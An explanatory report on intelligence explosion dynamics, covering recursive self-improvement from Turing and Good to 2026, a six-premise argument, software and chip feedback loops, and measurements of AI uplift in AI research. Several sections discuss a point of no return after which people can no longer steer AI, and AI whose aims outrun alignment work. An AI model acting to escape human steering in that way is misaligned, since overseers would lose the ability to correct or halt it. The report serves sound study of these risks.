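# Intelligence explosion dynamics: how slow early gains from AI-driven research could compound past a point of no return

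## The idea of an intelligence explosion and the argument in steps

An intelligence explosion is a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. This definition comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a policy article whose signatories include the machine-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. The idea rests on a feedback loop in which people build AI systems that help with AI research, and the research yields better systems that help more. A partial version of this loop already exists, since AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

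Nobody knows whether AI will keep giving useful but limited help with AI research, or whether each improvement will speed up the next. The worry is that progress could start slowly enough to alarm few people, then speed up and pass a point after which people can no longer steer it. Meanwhile, alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, might fall behind.

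### From Turing to "recursive self-improvement"

The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester, Turing (1951) predicted that once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, though the passage does not have them redesigning one another. Turing thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

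I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, added the idea that machines could design better machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design a better one, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

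Many people have criticized that adverb. Good's definition guarantees the first step, because a machine that is better than every engineer at engineering can improve on their work, but it doesn't guarantee that later improvements will be as large. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Using a series of economic models, they argue that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if some input that machines cannot replace limits the process.

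Good hedged more than his famous sentence suggests. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he valued it at a million times the worth of the economist J. M. Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative. He also expected an interim in which the best intellectual work would come from people and machines in very close partnership, which fairly describes AI research in 2026.

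The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Its origin is uncertain, but Cunningham and colleagues say the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised it and plausibly coined it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used it to define a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and improve itself. He contrasted a slow takeoff lasting months or years with a "hard" takeoff lasting weeks or hours, and thought a very fast takeoff was most likely.

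*Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes the mechanism. An AI might be asked, as an ordinary programming job, to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If it stores its own memories with the old algorithm, it can install the new one in itself and become a better programmer for the next job. Yudkowsky wanted the term to cover an AI rewriting its own code but not humanity inventing farming. He did not think the result had to be fast. A compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run) can optimise itself once, gain perhaps 50 percent in speed, and never improve again. He expected recursive self-improvement either to level off or to accelerate explosively, with very little room in between.

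The economist Robin Hanson, debating Yudkowsky that month, argued that such feedback loops were not new. Growth theory has many loops in which one kind of growth makes another easier. For example, a larger population contains more inventors, and cheaper transport allows a more specialised economy, which then improves transport. Hanson argued that finding models in which growth explodes is little evidence of whether it will explode in reality.

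### What AI progress is made of

The loop that people debate in 2026 resembles a company more than a lone program editing its memory. Its inputs are compute (the hardware and processing used to train models, run experiments and run finished models), data, algorithms, and the labour of the researchers and engineers who put these together. Chan and colleagues divide the resulting advances into hardware (more and better chips) and software (better data, algorithms, code and research processes).

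Algorithmic efficiency measures part of the software side. It rises when developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple measure of it, the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months.

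For most of the history of AI research, people supplied all the labour, and their numbers did not depend much on how good the latest model was. Once AI supplies some of that labour, the output of the research becomes one of its inputs. Most of the technical dispute is about whether and how this changes the shape of the growth curve.

### Linear, exponential and super-exponential growth

Yudkowsky used a bond to explain the effect of feedback. Suppose a $100 bond pays 10 percent a year. An owner who spends the interest receives the same amount every year, so the total grows linearly, from $10 after one year to $20 after two and $30 after three. If the owner reinvests the interest instead, the investment grows exponentially, by 10 percent every year, and the total gain is $10 after one year, $21 after two and $33.10 after three.

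In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, as if the bank paid a higher interest rate on a larger balance. The table compares the three kinds of growth from the same starting level. The super-exponential column follows the formula 6/(6 − *t*), where *t* is the time in years, and its percentage growth rate at each moment is proportional to its current level.

| Year | Linear (+0.2 a year) | Exponential (+20% a year) | Super-exponential | Its growth over the year before |
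|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 25% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 33% |
| 4 | 1.80 | 2.07 | 3.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.49 | 6.00 | 100% |
| 5.9 | 2.18 | 2.93 | 60.00 | |

After one year the columns agree exactly. After two years the last curve is 4 percent above the exponential, a gap that noisy measurement could easily hide. By year 5.9 it is twenty times as high as the exponential, and at year 6 its formula gives infinity.

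Some models of an intelligence explosion predict infinite capability in finite time, but real AI systems will not become infinitely capable. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone working on such models believes they will, and reads the prediction as a sign that something outside the model must take over before then. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity in finite time.

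Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use the term more loosely, to mean years of progress in months or less. This report uses the looser sense, which is more common in policy discussion.

### Three meanings of one term

The term "recursive self-improvement" causes even more confusion. In a July 2026 note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, two people who co-wrote the economics paper distinguished three current uses. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use the term for any feedback from AI capabilities into AI improvement. Others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential. A third group, including Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, uses it for AI that develops its successor fully autonomously.

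In the survey *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) reports that Clark distinguishes a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor by itself, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories begins to compound.

Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about a company and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun there. A laboratory whose AI writes most of the code but whose staff still choose the research meets the first definition and fails the third. Determining whether it meets the second requires measurement. Neither of the two stronger definitions implies the other. Fully automated research could still slow down if each discovery were much harder than the last, and progress could accelerate while people still did a few tasks.

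Other papers draw the line elsewhere. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires an improvement to increase the system's capacity to improve, and better scores on its ordinary tasks are not enough. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) turns a similar idea into a test. A system must help build a successor that is better at improving AI, either because the successor needs less work to make the next step of similar size or because it gets further with the same resources. These gains must also continue in later successors.

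The word "self" can also mislead. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), use it to mean only that the process acts on itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise allows the loop to run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together, with no single program rewriting its own code. The critic Eryk Salvaggio, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), asks what exactly the "self" is, because each improvement loop has to replace human judgement with some automatic signal, and a signal that works for code, where a machine can check the answer, may not work for choosing what to research.

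From here on, "recursive self-improvement" is used in Ord's broad sense to mean AI helping to make better AI, whether people do nearly all of the work or none, and whether the gains explode or fizzle out. "Self-sustaining acceleration", a term from Cunningham and colleagues, is the stronger idea of progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or compute.

### The argument in six premises

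The worry about a slow start and a late loss of control bundles together several claims that a person can accept or reject separately.

1. AI speeds up AI research appreciably.
2. The feedback is strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns.
3. No bottleneck stops the acceleration early.
4. A slow start is compatible with rapid growth later.
5. There is a point after which people can no longer steer the process.
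6. Alignment research does not speed up as much as research on capabilities.

Premise 1 is easy to overstate because "speed-up" can refer to two different quantities. Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' effective work, and acceleration is the factor by which AI progress as a whole runs faster. If AI doubles what a laboratory's staff can do, the uplift is 2, but the acceleration is smaller if experiments still have to wait for the same chips. Premise 1 alone implies only that better AI arrives sooner than it otherwise would, and it can be true even if premise 2 is false.

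Diminishing returns, the subject of premise 2, mean that each further improvement takes more research effort than the last. A toy calculation shows why a threshold appears. Suppose each improvement makes possible another that is *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.5, the whole series adds up to 2 times the first improvement, and if *k* is 0.9, it adds up to 10 times. If *k* is above 1, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky took this picture from nuclear fission, where a chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more and grows if it leads to 1.0006. Even at 0.9994, the series adds up to about 1,667 times the first improvement, so a loop below the threshold can still produce large gains. Economists represent this balance in a growth model with one central number, the returns to research effort. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that progress can accelerate over calendar time even while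 every step takes more work, as long as the amount of work done grows faster still.

A bottleneck is an input that cannot be replaced by adding more of the other inputs. Chan and colleagues name experimental compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as long training runs. If only premise 3 fails, the result is a spurt, in which AI progress speeds up and then slows when the scarce input limits it, perhaps at a much higher level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues stress that acceleration at one moment does not guarantee acceleration afterwards, because the strength of the feedback can change. If premises 1 to 3 all hold, the result is an intelligence explosion, or at least the conditions for one.

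Premise 4 concerns what people can infer from early evidence, and does not make the loop any more powerful. If it is true, modest gains today do not rule out an explosion later, and people who wait for dramatic gains before acting could act too late. If it is false, any explosion would bring dramatic gains from the start, so their absence would be reassuring. An explosion could still happen in that case, but it would not surprise people after a period of modest gains.

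Premise 5 shifts the argument from speed to control. A point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer appreciably change the outcome. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes it from the moment when harm becomes visible. The premise can fail even if the first four hold, since governments or companies might keep the ability to halt very fast progress. It can also hold without an explosion. Chan and colleagues warn that people who take less part in AI research could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. This could happen whether progress is fast or slow, because it depends on how much of the work people hand over.

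Premise 6 determines how bad it would be to lose the ability to steer. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as technical safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's capacity to respond. Chan and colleagues allow that AI could also accelerate safety research. If it did so enough for safety research to keep pace, only premise 6 would be false, and people might pass the point of no return with AI that resembles the docile machine Good described. If premise 6 holds but premise 5 does not, alignment research falls behind, but people can still stop to let it catch up. The worst conclusion, that people lose control of AI systems whose aims nobody has made safe, requires both premises.

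The six premises are not independent, so it would be a mistake to give each a probability, say 80 percent, and multiply them to get 26 percent. If the feedback in premise 2 were well above the threshold, AI researchers would also have more capacity to find ways around the bottlenecks in premise 3. The faster the resulting growth, the less time people would have to notice the point in premise 5 before passing it.

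## How AI improves its own software and hardware

AI can help improve itself in several ways, some much faster than others. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. AI can write better software for AI, design better chips, and, together with robots, build more chips and chip factories. A fourth loop is economic and works even if AI does no research. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more compute.

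The time a loop takes to complete one cycle, which Ord calls the generation time, matters as much as how much the loop gains per cycle. A loop that adds 10 percent to its output every month multiplies that output by 3.1 in a year, more than a loop that takes a year to double its output.

### The software loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts data, algorithms, neural network structure, prompts and "scaffolding" as software. Scaffolding is the ordinary code around a model that lets it use tools or work with other models.

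The loop begins with a model that can do part of a research engineer's job, writing the code for an experiment, running it and reading the results. Ord's early examples include a 2016 system that found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, and AI that ran experiments in 2026 to improve other AI systems. Chan and colleagues describe a pipeline that came up with research ideas, tested them and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Models can also produce training data. In mathematics and coding, they attempt many problems, a program checks the answers, and the models learn from which attempts succeeded.

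The company then uses the results to build a better model. If that requires a new training run, Davidson and colleagues estimate a delay of about three months. Changes made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning on new examples or better scaffolding, take much less time. Once the new model is ready, it can start the next round almost immediately, because nobody has to manufacture or ship anything.

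A new model may be more capable than the last, or it may be cheaper to run. If it does the same work with half the computation, the company can run twice as many copies on the chips it already has. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. AI had not reached that level when they wrote in September 2026, but the estimate shows why a loop of AI improving AI could matter so much even on a fixed stock of chips.

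### How much of recent progress is software

AI software was already improving quickly while people did most of the research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) placed many models and tests on a single capability scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer who needs 10,000 chips for a training run today could reach the same capability with about 1,700 chips a year from now and 280 two years from now.

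This works out to a doubling every four to five months, about twice as fast as the nine-month doubling that Cunningham and colleagues found for reaching GPT-2's level. Part of the difference probably comes from newer training methods that teach models to solve problems, a skill that benchmarks measure but a test of text prediction does not.

Comparing this rate with the growth of training compute gives a rough estimate of software's share of AI progress. In March 2025, Davidson and colleagues used older estimates in which compute grew 4.2-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold. Because the two factors multiply, it is natural to compare their logarithms, which puts software's share at 43 percent. If algorithms improved sixfold a year and compute growth stayed the same, the share would be 56 percent.

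Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, puts the contribution of algorithms higher still, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the amount. Vladimir Nesov, replying on the forum LessWrong to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), suggested that the Mythos and Fable models probably used more than 10<sup>26</sup>.

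Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that as AI takes on more of the research into algorithms, capabilities may improve faster even if training runs don't grow much. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his comment in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

These figures show that better software can produce fast progress, but not how much of that progress came from AI, since people also invent algorithms. Hardware still matters too. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

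Software and hardware gains also can't be fully separated, because some software improvements depend on growing compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word, might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. Someone who measures only the large run will credit the whole factor of 4 to software, although most of the gain appeared only because compute had grown 100,000-fold. If compute stopped growing, gains of this kind would stop too. Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion driven by software alone. He thinks the effect is small, because he guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress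 every few months, and compute grows much less in that time. He wants the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve is a small working example of the software loop, with published numbers. It uses Google's Gemini language models to propose changes to a program. Automatic tests run and score each new version, and the most promising versions become the starting point for further changes.

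According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a scheduling rule that the system found had been recovering an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide compute for more than a year. AlphaEvolve also made a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, the model it runs on, 23 percent faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by only 1 percent, which implies that the multiplication had taken up about a twentieth of the total.

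One percent of a three-month training run is less than a day. At the sixfold annual rate, ordinary algorithmic progress achieves the same saving about every two days, and halving the training time would take 69 savings of this size. The loop was therefore real but very weak. The saving in labour may have mattered more, since experts used to take weeks to optimise this kind of code and AlphaEvolve needed only days of automated experiments.

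A year later the agent had many more uses. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the agent as a regular tool for designing TPUs, Google's AI chips. In 2025 the agent had proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU. By May 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was describing "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what a cache, a small and fast memory, should discard, a job that had previously taken people months. The payment company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and Google released it for general use in July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

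The 2026 account has no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it is hard to tell whether the loop became stronger or only broader. AlphaEvolve depends on tests that can score a program automatically, so Salvaggio's doubt about choosing what to research applies to it.

### The chip-design loop

Better chips improve AI even if the software stays the same, because developers can train larger models on them and run more copies. The improved AI can then help design the next chips. Davidson and colleagues call this the chip-technology loop, since it includes research on manufacturing methods as well as chip design.

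A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but the first few chips add little to the existing stock. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, and Davidson and colleagues estimate from this that printing as many chips as already exist would take around a year. Developers could shorten the wait by putting a larger share of the new chips into their biggest training runs. Advances in manufacturing take longer. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuits, has to build improved machines, and chip factories have to install them before the new machines can print anything.

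OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it and the chip company Broadcom had taken Jalapeño, a chip for running trained models, from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Tape-out is when the finished design goes to the factory. OpenAI said its own models had sped up parts of the work. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years as the usual time from concept to tape-out for such a chip.

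The two figures start from different points, though. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), writing for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, with design work starting in mid-2024. That is still fast. It puts tape-out in late 2025, while OpenAI planned to begin using the chip by the end of 2026. An AI that designs chips faster does little to shorten that gap of roughly a year between the finished design and useful work.

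It is uncertain how much of the speed came from AI. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeño inference processor* called the extent of AI's use unclear. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) later reported that AI explored possible designs, shortened the measurement and checking cycle, and helped optimise the arithmetic circuits. These details don't show how long the same team would have taken without AI.

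In OpenAI's tests, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak output as the comparison systems. A data centre with a fixed power supply could therefore run up to 1.9 times as many AI workers. OpenAI then had AI write new code for the chip, and on selected parts of one model this code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as human experts' code. The faster code required no further manufacturing, which illustrates how new hardware can give the software loop more to improve.

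Chip designers elsewhere are adopting AI agents too. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens all offer them, but the companies mean different things by "autonomous", and the agents still depend on older design tools (Downing, 2026, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*). Synopsys has built a platform with seven specialised agents and plans a general release by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). It is also working with OpenAI on a model that will operate the design tools itself (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*).

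In October 2026, Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents released a benchmark for AI-powered chip design. The best agent, running on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6 percent, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. The score suggests that full automation of chip design was still some way off, but it doesn't mean that AI can do only a sixth of a chip designer's job, because ChipAgents made the test hard on purpose.

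### Factories and money

The chip-production loop increases the number of chips. When the loop is fully automated, robots mine the raw materials, build the factories and run them. The extra chips are used to train better AI, which designs better robots. A new chip factory takes years to build, so the first cycle would also take years. Davidson and colleagues expect this loop to start last, partly because robotics had progressed more slowly than other areas of AI.

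An advantage of the loop in which robots build more robots and factories is that it can grow without new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, as long as raw materials don't run short. The software and chip-design loops need a constant supply of discoveries, which may become harder to find.

OpenAI describes the economic loop as a "flywheel". Efficient infrastructure allows better training, better models make better products, and the products bring in revenue that pays for the next generation of infrastructure. Some steps in this loop are faster than others. Customers can start paying for a better model as soon as it comes out, and a company that spends the money on renting existing data centres may get more compute within weeks or months. If everyone is trying to buy at once, one company can outbid the others, but the world's total supply grows only as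 fast as factories make chips. Investors can speed up the loop by providing money before the revenue arrives, but this doesn't shorten the time it takes to build a factory.

### Why most authors expect software to move first

AI researchers work entirely on computers. AI companies can record how their own staff do research, train models on those records, and benefit directly when the models take over the work. Chan and colleagues add that many tasks in AI research have clear measures of success. Chip research is harder to automate because individual specialists at other companies hold much of the knowledge and pass it on to apprentices, and because experiments need physical equipment. Chip production also requires manual work at every stage of the supply chain.

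Software also has the advantage of shorter delays. If AI took over software research and chip research on the same day, it could complete about four rounds of software improvement in the year it takes to manufacture a new stock of chips, even if each round included a full three-month training run.

Davidson and colleagues therefore distinguish three types of intelligence explosion by the loops that each would need.

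| Type | Loops needed | Longest delay | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Who would control it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | About 3 months, for training | About 50% | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms, mostly in the United States |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months, for printing chips | About 75% | The same owners, with influence for chip-industry countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands |
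| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | Years, for building factories | About 90% | A much wider group, probably including China and the Gulf states |

The percentages are rough judgements from March 2025 and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. They rise down the table because each type adds another source of feedback. So if the software loop were too weak to cause an explosion by itself, the additional feedback could still cause one, though it would probably take longer to begin.

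An intelligence explosion could follow one of three scenarios, measured in effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). In the gradual scenario, improvements in software and chip technology are not enough to cause an explosion by themselves. A full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later. In the bumpy scenario, a burst of software progress raises effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows, and the hardware feedback loops take over after a delay. In the rapid scenario, software progress raises effective compute a millionfold or more, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips. A growth model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) combines software and hardware feedback.

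The type of explosion also affects who could steer it. Building factories involves many companies and governments, any of which might refuse to cooperate, but a software explosion could happen inside one company, on chips it already owns. Forethought notes that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking hardware, which would reveal little about rapid progress on unchanged hardware. This is already a problem for laws that apply only above a certain amount of training compute. According to IT之家, McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations could miss some highly capable models, and since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10<sup>25</sup>.

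### The objection from the history of chips

For decades, engineers have used computers to lay out and check new chips, and faster chips have made those tools more powerful. This feedback loop has not caused an explosion, so a sceptic can reasonably ask why AI should be any different.

Chan and colleagues accept that older technologies also had feedback loops, but they reply that AI may be new in how much of the work it could do. As AI replaces people in more research tasks, each improvement to it accelerates a larger part of the process.

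Suppose a chip project takes 100 weeks, of which 10 are computation and 90 are human work, with no overlap. If computers become twice as fast, the project takes 95 weeks. Even infinitely fast computers would only cut it to 90. Now suppose AI takes over 80 of the human weeks and at first works as fast as the people did. Machines then account for 90 of the 100 weeks, so doubling their speed cuts the project to 55 weeks, saving 45 weeks instead of 5.

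The remaining 10 weeks of human work limit the speed-up to a factor of ten, however fast the machines become. So the reply shows why the long, fairly steady history of computer-aided chip design is a poor guide to what happens when the human share approaches zero, but it doesn't show that partial automation must lead to an explosion.

A second difference is the supply of researchers. Chan and colleagues note that hardware, like agriculture and drug development, has needed many more researchers to keep progress at the same rate. Faster chips did not create more chip designers, so companies had to hire and train them. If AI did all the research, making AI more efficient would enlarge the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply an automated workforce by 100 over months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took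 seven decades to grow that much. At a sixfold efficiency gain each year, the hundredfold increase would take about two years and seven months, assuming that running models becomes more efficient as quickly as training them does.

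## How much AI sped up AI research by late 2026

Anthropic's models probably improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before, and AI itself probably caused most of the speed-up. METR reached this conclusion after eleven weeks inside the company, and its estimate is the most thorough from outside Anthropic so far. The estimate supports premise 1, that AI speeds up AI research appreciably. The size of the effect is much less certain, because Anthropic kept most of the evidence secret and some independent checks found little or no effect.

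Nearly every figure that a laboratory publishes about its engineers refers to the uplift AI gives their work, whereas METR's factor of two refers to the acceleration of AI progress as a whole. A company could have an uplift of 4 and an acceleration of 1.6 at the same time.

### Code and staff estimates inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Anthropic first released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines of code measures quantity but not quality.

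In March 2026 the company also polled 130 people on its research teams about a new model, Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true increase was somewhat lower.

Even so, an uplift of 4 is a very strong claim. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that Anthropic would then be equally happy to keep AI or to give it up in exchange for its technical staff working four times as fast, including in their thinking and meetings. The essay calls this very unlikely.

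Anthropic also reported that the share of its research and development done with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. This is a large increase in delegation, but it doesn't measure how much research sped up, because Claude may do the delegated tasks slowly, or they may be unimportant.

Some of the company's tests have a fixed goal and a clear score. In one, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. These results are strong evidence that Claude can optimise code inside a well-defined experiment, but this is a small part of an AI researcher's job.

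Another test measured research judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off on an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the answers. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. The improvement between models is informative, but the results don't show how models compare with researchers in general, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had chosen badly.

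### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa worked out what the eightfold figure implies about uplift. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, and extra code is worth less if thinking, planning and reading results go no faster. The simplest economic model of this gives

U = M<sup>β</sup>

where *U* is the uplift, *M* is the increase in code output and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If they spent half their time coding, eight times the code gives an uplift of 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or 2.83. The result depends heavily on that share, which Kwa took from asking people what seemed reasonable. At 30 percent the same formula gives 1.9, and at 70 percent it gives 4.3.

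The formula also assumes that code can partly replace other research work, but the exact degree has little effect on the uplift, which stays within 3 percent of 2.83 over the range that Kwa considers plausible. If code could not replace other work at all, each experiment would need a fixed amount of both. Researchers who used to spend half their time coding could then only double their other work, even if coding took no time, and they would have no use for more than twice the code. An eightfold increase in code rules this case out. At the other extreme, if code were an excellent replacement, researchers would spend almost all their time coding, and they would need to code only about four times as fast to produce eight times as much.

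The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. It falls further if AI uses more lines to do the same thing. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. At the middle value of 1.83, Anthropic's real increase in code output would be 4.4-fold and the uplift about 2.

Researchers may also write code that they barely need. Kwa's colleagues at METR built a tool to draw the dependencies between tasks in a project, which nobody would have written by hand. In a more useful example from Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic lists it as work that would not otherwise have happened, so it doesn't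 count as four years of progress on better models.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though some colleagues at METR disagree. To convert uplift into research speed, Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed grows with labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. With compute held fixed, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling research speed would require an uplift of 3.5. This helps explain how Anthropic could write in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling its pace of progress, even though its engineers were producing several times as much code.

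### What people report and what trials measure

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them, which weakens staff polls as evidence. The clearest evidence of this comes from a trial in which METR (2025) randomly decided, for each task, whether experienced open-source developers could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

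This result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, since the tools are from early 2025, and it covers only 16 developers. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what the developers believed and what was measured is still a reason to distrust self-reports. METR later tried to measure the effect of newer tools, but it could not run a proper trial because developers had become too reluctant to work without AI. Kwa takes this reluctance as a sign that the uplift had become large. That may be right, but Kwa also points out that writing code with AI is often more fun, and people may refuse to give up a tool for that reason too.

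Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked separately how AI affected the speed and the value of their work. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of days, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. The median respondent reported doing tasks 3 times as fast with AI. METR asked in three ways how much more value respondents produced, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much.

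The gain in value is closer than the gain in speed to the uplift that matters for the feedback loop, so the survey suggests cutting speed claims by a third to a half. Asked the same question about each date, the median respondent estimated that AI increased value by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027.

Even these figures may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to do so. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could find public results of the work for two of them, and both had overstated the gain. However, few respondents probably worked at frontier laboratories, where people have better models and far more compute to run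 them on.

In May, METR (2026) had raised similar objections to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the survey was too small and coarse to show much about risk. METR now advises laboratories to ask managers about the value their teams produce instead of asking individuals about their own speed.

Benchmarks can mislead in the same direction. METR's *Notes* reports a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed all the automated tests on a popular coding benchmark. In 2025, an agent's code on tasks from the developer trial had very rarely passed human review, so quality was improving quickly, but test scores were still a poor guide to useful work.

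### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

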